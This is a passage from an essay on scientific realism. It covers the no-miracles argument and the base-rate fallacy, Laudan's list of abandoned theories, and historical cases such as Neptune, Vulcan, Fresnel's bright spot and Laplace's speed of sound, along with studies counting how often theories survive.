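Retail arguments can avoid this problem when scientists know the relevant base rate. In the search for the W particle, which carries one of the forces inside the atom's nucleus, physicists needed to know how often other processes would look like a W in their detectors. They could calculate this because other experiments had tested the theories of those processes. We have no similar way to work out how often theories in general are true.

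### Attempts to answer it

Psillos (2009) argued that it is sometimes acceptable to ignore base rates. He used an example by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a taxi hits someone at night and drives off. Of the city's taxis, 85% are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi was blue. Most people conclude that it was probably blue, but the probability is 41%, because there are so many more green taxis for her to mistake for blue ones.

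Psillos gave three reasons for ignoring the base rate, and Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, answers each of them:

- A witness who knows that most taxis are green will say "blue" only if she is sure, and scientists are similarly slow to call a theory true. Dyck replies that caution may not be enough. If only 1% of false theories pass and all true ones do, a successful theory still has just a 9% chance of being true when the base rate is 0.1%.
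- Only truth explains success, so a low base rate is irrelevant. But having a disease explains a positive test and being healthy doesn't, and no competent doctor would ignore how rare the disease is.
- If courts followed the base rate in many cases like this one, the green company would lose every time, although it would be responsible for only 59% of the accidents. Psillos thought this unfair. Dyck points out that if courts ignored the base rate, the blue company would lose every time while being responsible for even fewer. In any case, theories can't suffer injustice.

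Dyck is convincing on all three. In *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, Howson (2013) had already concluded that Psillos's attempt fails and that there is no realistic hope of reviving the argument.

A better reply is that scientists don't choose theories at random. Henderson (2017) argues in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy* that the objection assumes random sampling, which realists have no reason to accept. A chemist who proposes a new theory has already rejected many others that conflict with what she knows. The theories she tests may therefore be true much more often than theories in general. This could well be right, but we don't know how much more often they are true. Dyck adds that this selection should also make the false theories she tests succeed more often, because the chemist will have already rejected the obviously bad ones.

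Devitt (2019), in *The “No-Miracles Argument” Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, similarly replies that realists defend only a restricted group of current theories. According to *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022), a conference paper, people neglect a base rate only if they have access to it, which realists don't. That is a fair defence of the realists' reasoning habits. But realists who don't know the base rate can't say that a successful theory is probably true, just as a doctor who has no idea how common a disease is can't tell a patient that she probably has it.

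Worrall thinks that the whole calculation is a mistake. A doctor can imagine drawing patients at random from a population, but nobody draws theories from an urn, and it isn't clear what the urn would contain. As with "grue", anyone can invent endless rivals that fit the same data, and no fact determines how much weight each should get. Worrall therefore defends a more modest argument. It is implausible that a theory could predict something like the white spot without being on the right lines, so we should believe that it is, unless we find a reason not to. (He thinks that what such theories get right is the structure of the unobservable world, a view called *structural realism*.)

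Worrall rests this on intuition and says that realists have nothing stronger to offer. Magnus and Callender suspect that the intuition comes from neglecting base rates. Worrall answers that he knows about base rates and still feels it. But people who know that two lines are the same length can still see one as longer, so the feeling may persist after the correction without being right. He has a stronger case when he doubts that there is a single correct base rate. This weakens Howson's objection, but it also means that nobody can calculate how strongly the white spot supports Fresnel's theory.

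Realists could also keep inference to the best explanation and leave out the probabilities, but Dyck warns that this creates a problem. Suppose someone responds to new evidence by raising the probability of good explanations more than Bayes's theorem allows. A bookmaker could then offer her a series of bets that she would consider fair individually but that together lose her money whatever happens. To avoid this, she has to give good explanations a higher probability from the start, and she then needs a reason to think that they are true more often than bad ones.

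### Adding evidence from stability

Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, looks for other evidence that could make up for a low base rate. He considers only whether a theory is empirically adequate, not whether it is true. In his first model, success alone doesn't help much. If adequate theories always succeed and inadequate ones succeed a quarter of the time, a successful theory is more likely than not to be adequate only if the probability that it was adequate was above 20% before anyone tested it.

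Sprenger's second model takes into account that some theories have lasted for decades without a major change. If there were many good alternatives to a theory, scientists would probably have found one by now, so a long period of stability suggests that there are few. Sprenger assumes that a theory with j equally good alternatives has a 1/(j + 1) probability of being the adequate one, and he uses the same value for the probability that a successful theory stays in place. He also assumes that finding one alternative doesn't change the probability that there is another.

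Suppose there is only a 1% chance that a theory has no good alternatives. Under these assumptions, the chance that the theory is adequate is about 5% before anyone tests it. If inadequate theories succeed a quarter of the time, success raises that chance to 16%. If the theory has also been stable for decades, the chance rises to 68%.

The result in this example therefore depends mostly on stability, which can have other causes. Scientists may keep a theory because they trained in it, or because the alternatives are expensive to test. Sprenger still got favourable results when he assumed that scientists are slower to give up a theory. But he accepts that stability means little in a field where people are very reluctant to change their minds. He concludes that the no-miracles argument is strong for some theories and weak for others, as Magnus and Callender would expect of a retail argument.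 Van Fraassen could accept all of this, because Sprenger's argument goes no further than empirical adequacy.

### Counting the successes of a whole field

Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, accept that Howson refuted the argument about a single theory. But they think that a realist can do better by looking at how often theories in the same field succeed. Suppose that scientists in a field have tested N theories. A share R of them succeeded, and false theories succeed at a rate of at most K. Then:

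1. The number of successful theories is RN.
2. At most N of the theories are false, so at most KN theories are both false and successful.
3. The share of successful theories that are false is therefore at most KN/RN, which is K/R.

If 40% of a field's theories succeed and false ones succeed at most 5% of the time, at most 12.5% of the successful theories are false. This calculation doesn't need the base rate because R already reflects it. In the earlier table, only 5.9% of theories succeed when the base rate is 1%. If we found that 40% had succeeded, we could rule out such a low base rate, as long as we were right about K. At least 35% of the theories would have to be true, since false theories that succeed could make up no more than 5% of the total.

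The result depends heavily on both numbers. This table gives the largest possible share of false theories among the successful ones:

| Share of theories that succeed (R) | K = 1% | K = 5% | K = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | No limit |
| 30% | 3% | 17% | 83% |
| 60% | 2% | 8% | 42% |

A successful theory is more likely true than false whenever R is more than twice K. The mathematics is sound, but it leaves open where the values of R and K could come from.

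Drug trials come closest to providing them. Researchers can design a trial so that a useless drug has at most a 5% chance of appearing to work. If they run the trial properly, they know K in advance. They can estimate R from a public register of trials, provided it includes those with disappointing results. But this supports only the claim that a drug works. Doctors may still not know how it works, as with aspirin before 1971.

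R is harder to estimate for theories. Historians would have to count the failures, and many failed theories left no record. Dyck points out that these gaps are not random, so an estimate from the surviving records would be biased. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, replies that realists don't need an exact figure. If K were 5%, for example, it would be enough to know that R was above 10%.

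Nyström also defends the method against two objections by the philosopher Florian Boge. The first is that the success of old theories may be no guide to how a new one will do. Boge imagines a group of fairly successful weather forecasters in ancient Greece. A newcomer who also talks about the weather may use quite different methods, so we have no reason to expect her to do as well. Nyström answers that if we know only that she belongs to the group, the group's record is the best guide we have. Anyone who expects her to do worse should say what makes her different. This is a reasonable way to make an estimate, but we usually know more than that about a new theory. General relativity, for instance, differed from Newton's theory precisely where physicists had least experience.

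Boge's second objection concerns theories that contradict each other. Suppose a field has ten theories, at most one of which could be even approximately true. If five succeed, at least four of those are false, so false theories in this field succeed at least 44% of the time. Nyström agrees, but says this only shows that K is high in such a field. The argument is still valid, though its premise about K would be false.

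So realists need evidence that K is low. They can point to predictions so precise or surprising that a wrong theory would be very unlikely to get them right by luck, such as the strength of an electron's magnetism to nine decimal places. But a false theory can also predict accurately without luck. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics, which is false for objects moving close to the speed of light, because at ordinary speeds it gives almost the same answers as Einstein's.

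It may not even be clear which successful theories count as false. Dyck reports that philosophers disagree about the wave theory of light, which predicted the white spot. Some consider it approximately true. Larry Laudan denied that it was, because it described light as waves in the ether, an invisible medium that physicists no longer believe in. If Laudan was right, the wave theory raises K, by an amount that depends on how many other false theories made novel predictions.

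## Historical case studies: successful theories that were later rejected

People have long cited abandoned successful theories as a reason to distrust current ones. In the 1890s, writers in Paris argued about the "bankruptcy of science". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Leo Tolstoy expected later generations to regard some of the science of his day much as his own regarded medieval scholasticism. The critic Ferdinand Brunetière wrote after a visit to the Vatican that science was at least partly bankrupt. The physiologist Charles Richet replied that in 1823 two researchers had been almost certain nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood. Forty years later, others had isolated it and were studying it.

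The haemoglobin example is a good answer to anyone who thinks scientists will get stuck. But Tolstoy worried instead that much of what scientists thought they had already discovered would turn out to be wrong.

### Laudan's list

Laudan, in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), made this worry more precise. He listed twelve theories, or families of theories, that had once been successful and well confirmed, but whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, did not refer to anything. The list includes the ancient theory that crystal spheres carry the planets round the earth and the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. It also includes the ether and *caloric*, a weightless fluid that many physicists around 1800 identified with heat. Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory that we still think referred to real things, we could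 find half a dozen that mostly didn't.

He argued that realists can't rescue these theories by calling them approximately true. If there were nothing like genes, no theory of genes would be close to the truth, however well it predicted. Other theories referred to real things but were still badly wrong about them. Between about 1920 and 1960, for example, geologists explained a good deal about the continents while denying that continents move sideways.

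Realists often reply that they mean only mature sciences, a restriction that excludes the crystal spheres. But the ether belonged to nineteenth-century mathematical physics, which they usually count as mature. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity.

Laudan also questioned whether approximately true theories have to succeed. If a theory counts as approximately true when far more of its consequences are true than false, every consequence scientists have tested so far could still be false. He complained that no realist had defined approximate truth in a way that ruled this out.

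### A forecast or a set of counterexamples

Some philosophers use Laudan's list to argue that present theories will probably prove false too, an argument known as the pessimistic induction. Others use the list only as a set of counterexamples to the inference from success to truth. They argue that the success of quantum mechanics, for example, is not enough to show that it is true, without predicting whether it will prove false.

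The forecast needs a fair count of past theories, and Laudan's six-to-one ratio was a guess. It's also unclear how to count them, since physicists had separate ethers for light, gravity and other things, which could be one theory or several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the forecast ignores the evidence for each present theory. A patient who learns that most eighteenth-century remedies were useless should still look at the trial of the drug her doctor prescribed.

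The forecast that accepted theories will be rejected, as earlier ones were, also relies on induction and on historians' testimony. It can therefore count against those theories, but anyone who used it to reject induction or all expert testimony would be rejecting their own grounds for it.

Most realists claim only that successful theories tend to be approximately true, so a single counterexample doesn't refute them, just as kiwis don't refute the claim that birds fly. The philosopher Peter Lewis pointed out in 2001 that many successful theories can be false when true theories are rare, even if success is strongly linked to truth. If 100 of 5,000 theories are true, and all the true ones succeed along with 5% of the false ones, Laudan would have 245 successful but false theories for his list, although a true theory would be twenty times as likely to succeed as a false one.

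Counterexamples do more damage to a realist who relies on striking predictions. Worrall admits that if even a minority of the theories that made such predictions were radically false, nobody could call it a miracle when a radically false theory made one. So the number of counterexamples matters less than how wrong the theories with the most striking predictions were.

### Neptune, Vulcan and Mercury's orbit

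By the 1840s, Uranus was about two arcminutes, or a fifteenth of the moon's apparent width, from the position astronomers had calculated using Newton's theory of gravitation. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge independently proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and calculated where that planet must be. Johann Galle in Berlin received Le Verrier's prediction on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within one degree of the predicted place.

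Le Verrier also studied Mercury. Its perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the sun, shifts slightly around the sun with each orbit. In modern figures, it moves 574 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for 531 of these, leaving 43 unexplained. At 43 arcseconds a century, the perihelion would take three million years to circle the sun, but astronomers had tracked Mercury carefully enough to be sure that the extra motion was real.

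Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, advances slightly faster than Newtonian gravity predicts. Le Verrier put the excess at 38 arcseconds per century, and in 1859 he proposed that one or more unseen bodies inside Mercury's orbit were causing it. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him that he had seen a small dark disc cross the sun that March. Le Verrier questioned him in person and was convinced, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, especially during eclipses. Two Americans reported seeing it in 1878, but nobody could confirm their sightings because the planet does not exist.

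Others tried changing the law of gravity. Newton held that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and in 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested replacing the power 2 with 2.00000016. He had chosen the number to fit Mercury's motion, but it gave the wrong motion for the moon.

In November 1915, Albert Einstein derived the missing motion from general relativity, which treats gravity as a curvature of space and time instead of a force. His theory adds an angle of 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)), in radians, to each orbit, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the about 415 orbits it completes each century. Einstein knew what answer he needed, but his formula contains no number he could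 have adjusted to get it.

The discovery of Neptune depended on Newton's law and on the claim that planets pull on one another, but not on everything Le Verrier assumed. He started from Bode's law, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances, and placed Neptune 36 times as far from the sun as the earth is, when the true figure is 30. His error did little harm, because in the decades when Neptune pulled hardest on Uranus, the real planet and the calculated one lay in nearly the same direction. In general relativity, Newton's law is still a very close approximation for slow bodies in weak gravity, but gravity is no longer a force of attraction.

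Vulcan was a reasonable guess in 1859 because the same reasoning had led to the discovery of Neptune. Le Verrier could not have known from the past success of Newton's theory that the sun's gravity near Mercury was strong enough to make the theory's predictions measurably wrong.

### Fresnel's bright spot

Arago found a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a metal disc two millimetres wide. Every point on the disc's edge is the same distance from that spot, so light waves that bend round the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another. Elsewhere in the shadow, some waves have travelled further than others, and they largely cancel out.

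Laudan credits this success to theories of the ether, and he is right that Fresnel believed in one. But Fresnel's calculation of the spot requires only that light consists of waves that spread, reinforce and cancel. Sound waves in air do the same, and a round obstacle in front of a loudspeaker can produce a loud spot in the middle of its sound shadow.

Fresnel relied more on the ether in another of his successes. In the 1820s he worked out how much light a transparent surface reflects by treating the ether as an elastic material that is denser in glass than in air. When light strikes glass head-on, the amplitude (height) of the reflected wave is (n − 1)/(n + 1) times that of the incoming wave, where n measures how much the glass slows light. For ordinary glass n is about 1.5, which gives 0.2. Brightness is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the surface reflects 4% of the light.

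Physicists still use Fresnel's equations but now derive them from Maxwell's theory, in which the amplitude is the strength of an electric field rather than the size of a movement in the ether. Most physicists gave up the ether altogether after Einstein's work of 1905.

### Laplace and the speed of sound

Newton calculated the speed of sound as √(p/ρ), where p is the pressure of the air and ρ its density. According to Finn's *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, this gave 979 feet per second in the second edition of the *Principia*, while the best measurements at the time gave 1,142. To explain the gap, Newton supposed that solid particles take up a tenth of any line through the air and that sound crosses them instantly. This raised his figure to 1,088, and he attributed the remaining difference to water vapour. Later physicists dismissed this explanation, but in 1759 Leonhard Euler admitted that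 nobody had found the true one.

By 1802 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had found why sound travels faster than Newton thought. A sound wave squeezes the air as it passes, which heats the air too quickly for the heat to escape. The hotter air pushes back harder, which speeds up the wave. The formula becomes √(γp/ρ), where p is the air's pressure, ρ is its density, and γ is the heat needed to warm some air by one degree when it is free to expand, divided by the heat needed when it can't expand.

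Laplace used caloric to explain why squeezing a gas warms it. He thought that the squeezing frees some of the gas's latent, or hidden, caloric, which raises the temperature. Physicists now say that squeezing a gas does work on it and makes its molecules move faster.

In 1816 Laplace calculated γ from measurements by F. Delaroche and J. E. Bérard, who had found that air at a 36% higher pressure gave off 24% more heat. Using his theory of caloric, he took γ to be 36/24, or 1.5. Finn points out that the measurement was wrong and that the increase in heat should also have been 36%. With that figure, Laplace's method would have made γ equal to 1, which gives Newton's formula with no correction.

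In 1823 he used a value of 1.3748, which Joseph Gay-Lussac and J. J. Welter had obtained by experiments on quickly compressed air. Finn considers this last calculation essentially independent of any theory of heat. In metres per second, the results were:

| Calculation | Calculated speed | Measured speed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, second edition | 298 | 348 |
| Laplace, 1816 | 345 | 337 |
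| Laplace, 1823 | 338 | 341 |

By 1823, Laplace's successful correction to the calculated speed of sound depended only on the fact that quick compression heats air and on a measurement of that effect. Physicists still accept both, though their value for γ, the ratio of air's specific heats, is slightly higher. Laplace changed his account of caloric several times in twenty years but kept the correction throughout, so it can't have depended on the details of any one account.

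Chang (2002) argues in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* that the belief that caloric was a material was central to the caloric theory's successes. The Victorian scholar William Whewell had remarked that Laplace's hypothesis about gases relied entirely on heat being material. Laplace's 1816 calculation did rely on this assumption, because he needed his theory to turn a measurement into a value for γ. But the result was nearly right by luck, so it is poor evidence that the caloric theory was responsible for the success.

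### Believing part of a theory

In the early 1990s, the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos separately proposed *selective realism*, the view that realists should believe only the parts of a theory that its successes depended on. Kitcher distinguished these working parts from things that scientists thought had to exist but that did nothing in their explanations. The calculation of the bright spot, for example, depends on waves but not on the ether. If scientists have generally kept the working parts of old theories, Laudan's list is much less worrying for realists.

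Sometimes a prediction depends on only part of an assumption. Peter Vickers and Mario Alai suggested that if an assumption helps make a prediction only because it implies some weaker claim, we should believe just the weaker claim. Laplace assumed that squeezing air heats it by releasing caloric. This implies that squeezing air heats it, which is all he needed for his 1823 prediction.

The rule is sensible, but it may leave realists with very little. Anyone with a bicycle pump can check that squeezing air heats it, so van Fraassen could accept that claim too. To learn something about unobservable things from Laplace's success, a realist has to find a claim that is weaker than Laplace's theory of caloric but stronger than the claim that squeezing air heats it.

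Worrall would keep the equations, because his structural realism holds that successful theories correctly describe how unobservable things are related, though perhaps not what those things are. Henri Poincaré had made a similar reply to the talk of bankruptcy in 1900, arguing that Fresnel's equations remain true because they express real relations, whatever we call the things related. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Worrall writes that more carried over from Fresnel to Maxwell than correct predictions, but less than Fresnel's full theory of what light is.

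Structural realism fits the case of Fresnel's equations very well, because physicists kept them unchanged. It fits Newton's law of gravitation less well, because that law survived only as an approximation. A more general objection comes from the mathematician Max Newman, who raised it in 1928 against a similar view of Bertrand Russell's. Suppose all you know about seven hidden objects is that some relation links them in a ring. You can always find such a relation by putting the objects in any order and pairing each with the next, and the last with the first. So you have learned little beyond how many objects there are. Worrall thinks structural realists can answer Newman, but they have to claim more than that some relation exists.

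A few cases are awkward for both views. In 1916, Arnold Sommerfeld found a correct formula for small splittings in the lines of hydrogen's spectrum by assuming that the electron orbits the nucleus in ellipses. Physicists now get the same formula from a theory in which the electron has no such path and the splitting depends partly on the electron's spin, which nobody had thought of in 1916. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (Vickers 2013) lists this case among twenty challenges to realists. A structural realist can point out that the formula survived, but physicists have dropped most of Sommerfeld's reasons for it.

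### Picking out the right parts in advance

Selective realists study old theories whose fate they already know. In *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003) suspected them of choosing the essential parts of those theories with present theories in mind. He later explained that this makes the results look better than they are, because if realists use today's physics to decide both which parts of a theory were true and which parts produced its successes, the two are almost bound to match.

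Stanford also showed that leading scientists at the time had chosen different parts of their theories as indispensable. Maxwell insisted that energy travelling from one body to another must be in some material substance on the way. Antoine Lavoisier wrote that one can hardly think about heat without supposing a special fluid. If scientists as good as these were wrong about which parts were indispensable, we may be wrong about the parts we choose in our own theories.

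Psillos replies that we can find out why a theory succeeded without knowing what replaced it. For example, Einstein took it for granted that Newton's law explains 531 arcseconds of Mercury's motion, which can be worked out without relativity. Lavoisier's work also supports realism more than Stanford suggests. Finn notes that when Lavoisier and Laplace measured the heat capacity of air in the 1780s, they pointed out that it mattered little what anyone thought heat was. So scientists could, at least sometimes, tell which of their results would still hold if they changed their minds about caloric.

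Vickers has considered a "recipe" for identifying some of the working and idle parts of a theory in advance. The rule about weaker claims can also help, because anyone can apply it to a theory still in use. A careful reader of Fresnel in 1819 could have noticed that the bright spot would appear whatever the ether was made of. But the rule is more useful for identifying what not to believe than what to believe. A part may seem indispensable today only because nobody has found a way to do without it, as happened with Maxwell's medium.

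Even the parts of a rejected theory that survive may do so for reasons unrelated to truth. Stemeroff (2022) discusses the worry that keeping structure from old theories is just a practical habit of scientists, and Chang denies that survival is enough to infer truth. Psillos answers that truth best explains why the same claims remain useful in successive theories. This is another inference to the best explanation, so it will not persuade van Fraassen.

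### Theories nobody has thought of

Stanford's own argument against realism is about *unconceived alternatives*, theories that nobody has thought of but that would fit the present evidence as well as current theories do. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of. This reasoning is safe only if they have a complete list of the possible theories, and they don't. Stanford argues that past scientists repeatedly missed good alternatives that later scientists accepted, so today's scientists are probably missing some too.

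One of his examples is the German biologist August Weismann, who asked in 1892 how the cells of one body can be so different when they all come from a single egg. Weismann concluded that the hereditary material must divide unequally as the embryo grows, until each cell has only the part that makes it the kind of cell it is, and he called this conclusion "inevitable". He had not thought of the explanation biologists now accept, that nearly all the cells have the same genes but use different ones. Driesch's sea urchin experiments had already given reason to doubt Weismann's conclusion, because each half of a divided embryo could still grow into a whole animal.

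The main reply to the problem of unconceived alternatives is that a new theory need not be radically different from the old one. Weismann was right that the hereditary material is in the nucleus, and biologists kept this idea when they gave up his claim that the material is divided unequally between cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore argues that unconceived alternatives threaten realism only if the pessimistic induction does. If scientists usually keep the central claims of successful theories, realists can expect new theories and still believe those claims.

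That is a fair answer about the nucleus, but it is less reassuring about the ether, which Maxwell would certainly have called a central claim. Stanford acknowledged in 2003 that his argument applies only to beliefs people reach by eliminating rivals, and scientists don't reach all their beliefs that way. A biologist today can compare the DNA of a nerve cell with that of a liver cell, so she depends much less than Weismann did on having thought of every possibility.

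### What still works after the theory has gone

In December 1968, as Apollo 8 was returning from the moon, the astronaut Bill Anders told ground control, "I think Isaac Newton is doing most of the driving right now." Physicists had known for half a century that Newton's theory was not exactly true. But relativity changes its predictions for a spacecraft by a fraction of only roughly v²/c², where v is the spacecraft's speed and c is the speed of light. At Apollo's top speed of about 11 kilometres per second, the difference is a little over one part in a billion, or about half a metre over the distance to the moon. This is far less than the uncertainty in steering the spacecraft.

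Other space engineers do need Einstein's theory of relativity. The clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks at ground level. Light travels about 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds, so a navigation system that ignored the difference would soon be useless.

General relativity replaced Newton's theory, but the theory's successes still stand, and general relativity explains them. An astronaut can rely on Newton's equations if they are accurate for her journey, even if they aren't true of the whole universe. The pessimistic induction is therefore no reason to avoid travelling by spacecraft or plane.

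The new physics contains only part of the old as a special case. Laudan points out that the old physicists made claims about the ether's density and compressibility, and that nothing in relativity corresponds to these. No one knows in advance exactly where an accurate theory will start to fail, either. Le Verrier had excellent reasons to trust Newton's equations near Mercury, but the equations were off by 43 arcseconds a century.

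### Disputed descriptions and chosen examples

Many of these stories simplify what happened. Worrall admits in a footnote that the real history of the white spot was much less clear-cut than his version. The astronomers Joseph-Nicolas Delisle and Giacomo Maraldi had reported such a spot about a century before Arago, but their work seems to have attracted little notice.

Historians have to choose what to include in an account, and *Thinking through Historical Cases* warns that different accounts of the same episode can support different philosophical theories. A realist and her opponent may each find a respectable history that supports their position.

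Psillos and Chang disagree about how much the caloric theorists relied on the idea that heat is a material. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that basic standards of historical accuracy are enough to settle the dispute, by showing which side better describes what Lavoisier and the Scottish chemist Joseph Black said about the nature of heat. Those standards may well settle what the two men said, but it is harder to know what they could have discovered without the idea of caloric, because that can't be tested.

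Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, also warns that keeping or dropping a term can hide how much a theory has changed. For example, physicists dropped the word "ether" but kept "atom", even though the chemist John Dalton's atoms were indivisible and modern ones have parts.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Everything on Laudan's list dates from before the twentieth century, and he chose theories that had succeeded and then failed. Realists prefer to study theories from which something survived. Neptune, the bright spot and the speed of sound are well known partly because philosophers find them instructive, and nobody knows how typical they are. Cases like these can show how a theory succeeds despite serious mistakes. To find out how often that happens, philosophers have to choose past theories without regard to how they turned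 out. A few have tried to do this by drawing theories at random.

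## Counts and replications: how often theories, findings and treatments hold up

Philosophers often describe the history of science as a graveyard of theories. The best-known list of these abandoned theories has only twelve entries, and Laudan chose them himself. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, used a random sample instead. He searched Oxford's dictionaries of chemistry and physics and its companion to the history of modern science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit" (something that a theory says exists). He found 1,046 entries and used a random number generator to pick 40.

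By Mizrahi's count, scientists today accept 32 of the 40 sampled entries and have abandoned three (7.5%): the ether, absolute space and epigenesis. They still disagree about the other five, which include superstrings and the multiverse. Because the sample is small, the abandoned share of all 1,046 entries could easily be anywhere from 3% to 20%, but even 20% is far below Laudan's guess of six failures for every success, or about 86%.

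However, a modern dictionary of chemistry mostly covers what modern chemists use, so theories that survived are more likely to be in it. The sample also counts some ideas more than once, such as "resonance" and "mesomerism", which are two names for the same thing. A few verdicts are doubtful. Mizrahi lists jumping genes as debated, although Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. He lists epigenesis as abandoned, but biologists still accept its main idea, that an embryo's parts form gradually.

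Mizrahi also took 50 search results from life science journals, where he found 32 posits that scientists now accept, and 50 from physics journals, where he found 42. He compared these totals with Laudan's twelve failures. We can learn little from this comparison, because the articles date from 1982 onwards and naturally discuss things that scientists have believed since then.

Mizrahi's sample shows that scientists still accept most of what is in their current reference books, which is not very surprising. A fairer test would start with an old book, such as a physics textbook of 1850, pick 40 claims from it at random, and count how many of them physicists still accept.

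### The growth of science

In *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Ludwig Fahrbach objects that the theories on Laudan's list are too old. He measures scientific work by the number of journal articles, which has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. When a total keeps doubling, half of it dates from the latest doubling period, a quarter from the one before, and so on. If the doubling time is 20 years, three-quarters of all the articles published by 2010 appeared after 1970.

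Fahrbach estimates that at least 95% of all scientific work has taken place since 1915, and at least 80% since 1950. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, so the list samples only about the first 5% of that work. Fahrbach argues that the most successful theories have hardly changed in the last 50 to 80 years. His examples include evolution and the claims that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases and that the brain is a network of neurons.

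Fahrbach thinks his opponents will struggle to find even one or two convincing counterexamples from this period, but there is at least one good candidate. Until the mid-1950s, physicists believed that the mirror image of any physical process is also a possible process. Many experiments supported this, but none had tested it for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. When Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues tested it with radioactive cobalt, they found it was false. Fahrbach allows for a few exceptions, so this one does not refute him.

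A more serious difficulty is that Fahrbach chooses the most successful theories by today's standards, which tends to exclude theories that were once successful but later rejected. He partly avoids this problem by looking at what replaced the theories on Laudan's list. The present theories of heat, combustion and static electricity, for example, have all been stable for decades.

The number of articles may also be a poor measure of how thoroughly scientists have tested their theories. Physics World reported an analysis in which publications grew exponentially but a measure of knowledge grew only linearly. If evidence had accumulated at a constant rate from 1700 to 2010, only about a fifth of it would date from after 1950.

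Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, replies that earlier generations could have argued just as Fahrbach does. If the amount of scientific work doubles steadily, most of it is recent at any date. With a doubling time of 20 years, four-fifths of the scientific work done by 1900 dated from after about 1854. A physicist in 1900 could have pointed out that Newton's mechanics had survived all that work, but Einstein replaced it within two decades.

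In a later paper, *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach answers that the physicist of 1900 would have been arguing from much less successful theories. He says today's best theories have made many more correct predictions, and more varied ones, than any theory scientists later gave up. He recognises that critics will find it suspiciously convenient to say that success began to guarantee truth at about the level it has now reached.

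Fahrbach's answer is convincing for some theories. Since 1900, biologists have photographed viruses with electron microscopes and read their genes, which gives them several independent kinds of evidence that viruses cause disease. But many successes are not enough, since Newton's law of gravitation also had many, nearly all of them in weak gravity. Fahrbach has shown that Laudan's list is a poor sample, but we can't learn how likely a particular theory is to last by counting articles.

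### Why a long list of failures can mislead

Suppose there are ten fields of science, each with one accepted theory at a time. Nine have never changed their theory, and the tenth has changed its theory thirty times. A historian could then list thirty discarded theories and only ten current ones. That count would not show that most of the current theories will be discarded, because all thirty discarded theories came from one field.

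The philosopher Marc Lange called this mistake the *turnover fallacy*. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, explains it with a company board that has had 240 changes of membership in ten years. A new director might expect most of the board to be gone within a year, but perhaps all the changes were in one of the ten seats. To predict that most current theories will fail, one would have to show that at most times in the past, most of the theories accepted then were false.

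Saatsi replies that Laudan doesn't need the prediction. In the example, thirty of the forty successful theories that scientists have accepted were false, so success alone is a poor sign of truth in any field. A realist who answers that nine of the current theories have also lasted a long time needs an argument that success and longevity together are a sign of truth, and Saatsi knew of none. Sprenger's later model supplies part of that argument, but only for empirical adequacy.

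Lewis's objection, that most successful theories can be false simply because true ones are rare, also fits Laudan's guess of six to one. Wray (2013), in *Success and truth in the realism/anti-realism debate*, works through Lewis's figures for an imaginary science with 125 theories, five of them true. Four-fifths of the true theories succeed, and so do a fifth of the false ones:

| | True | False |
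|---|---|---|
| Successful | 4 | 24 |
| Unsuccessful | 1 | 96 |

Only one in seven of the successful theories is true, but that is still a far higher share than the one in 97 among the unsuccessful theories.

Wray accepts the arithmetic but objects, much as Howson did, that this is no help to realists, who want to believe today's successful theories.

Lewis thought that true theories may have been rare in the past and become common since. If 74% of today's theories succeed and his other figures still apply, 90% must be true, because false theories rarely succeed. Saatsi objects that nobody can say which theories belong in the count. Few succeed if we include every idea that scientists have ever proposed, but nearly all do if we include only those in textbooks, which leave out the failures. Lewis and Lange show that a long list of failures doesn't prove that today's theories are false, but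 neither gives us a reason to think they are true.

### Asking scientists what is settled

Vickers, who compiled the list of twenty challenges to realists, also thinks that many scientific claims will last as long as science does. *What is future-proof science?* sets out his test for recognising them. The relevant scientific community must be large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact. He advises people to rely on this agreement alone and not weigh the evidence themselves. Alai (2022), in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, explains that science is now so specialised that even individual scientists cannot examine all the evidence for most claims.

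This would be useful to a parent who wants to know the consensus on a vaccine but can't read the studies. Alai mentions the worry that scientists may agree for social reasons, for instance because they trained together or fear for their careers. Vickers's demand for diversity helps, since people with different backgrounds and interests are less likely to share the same blind spot.

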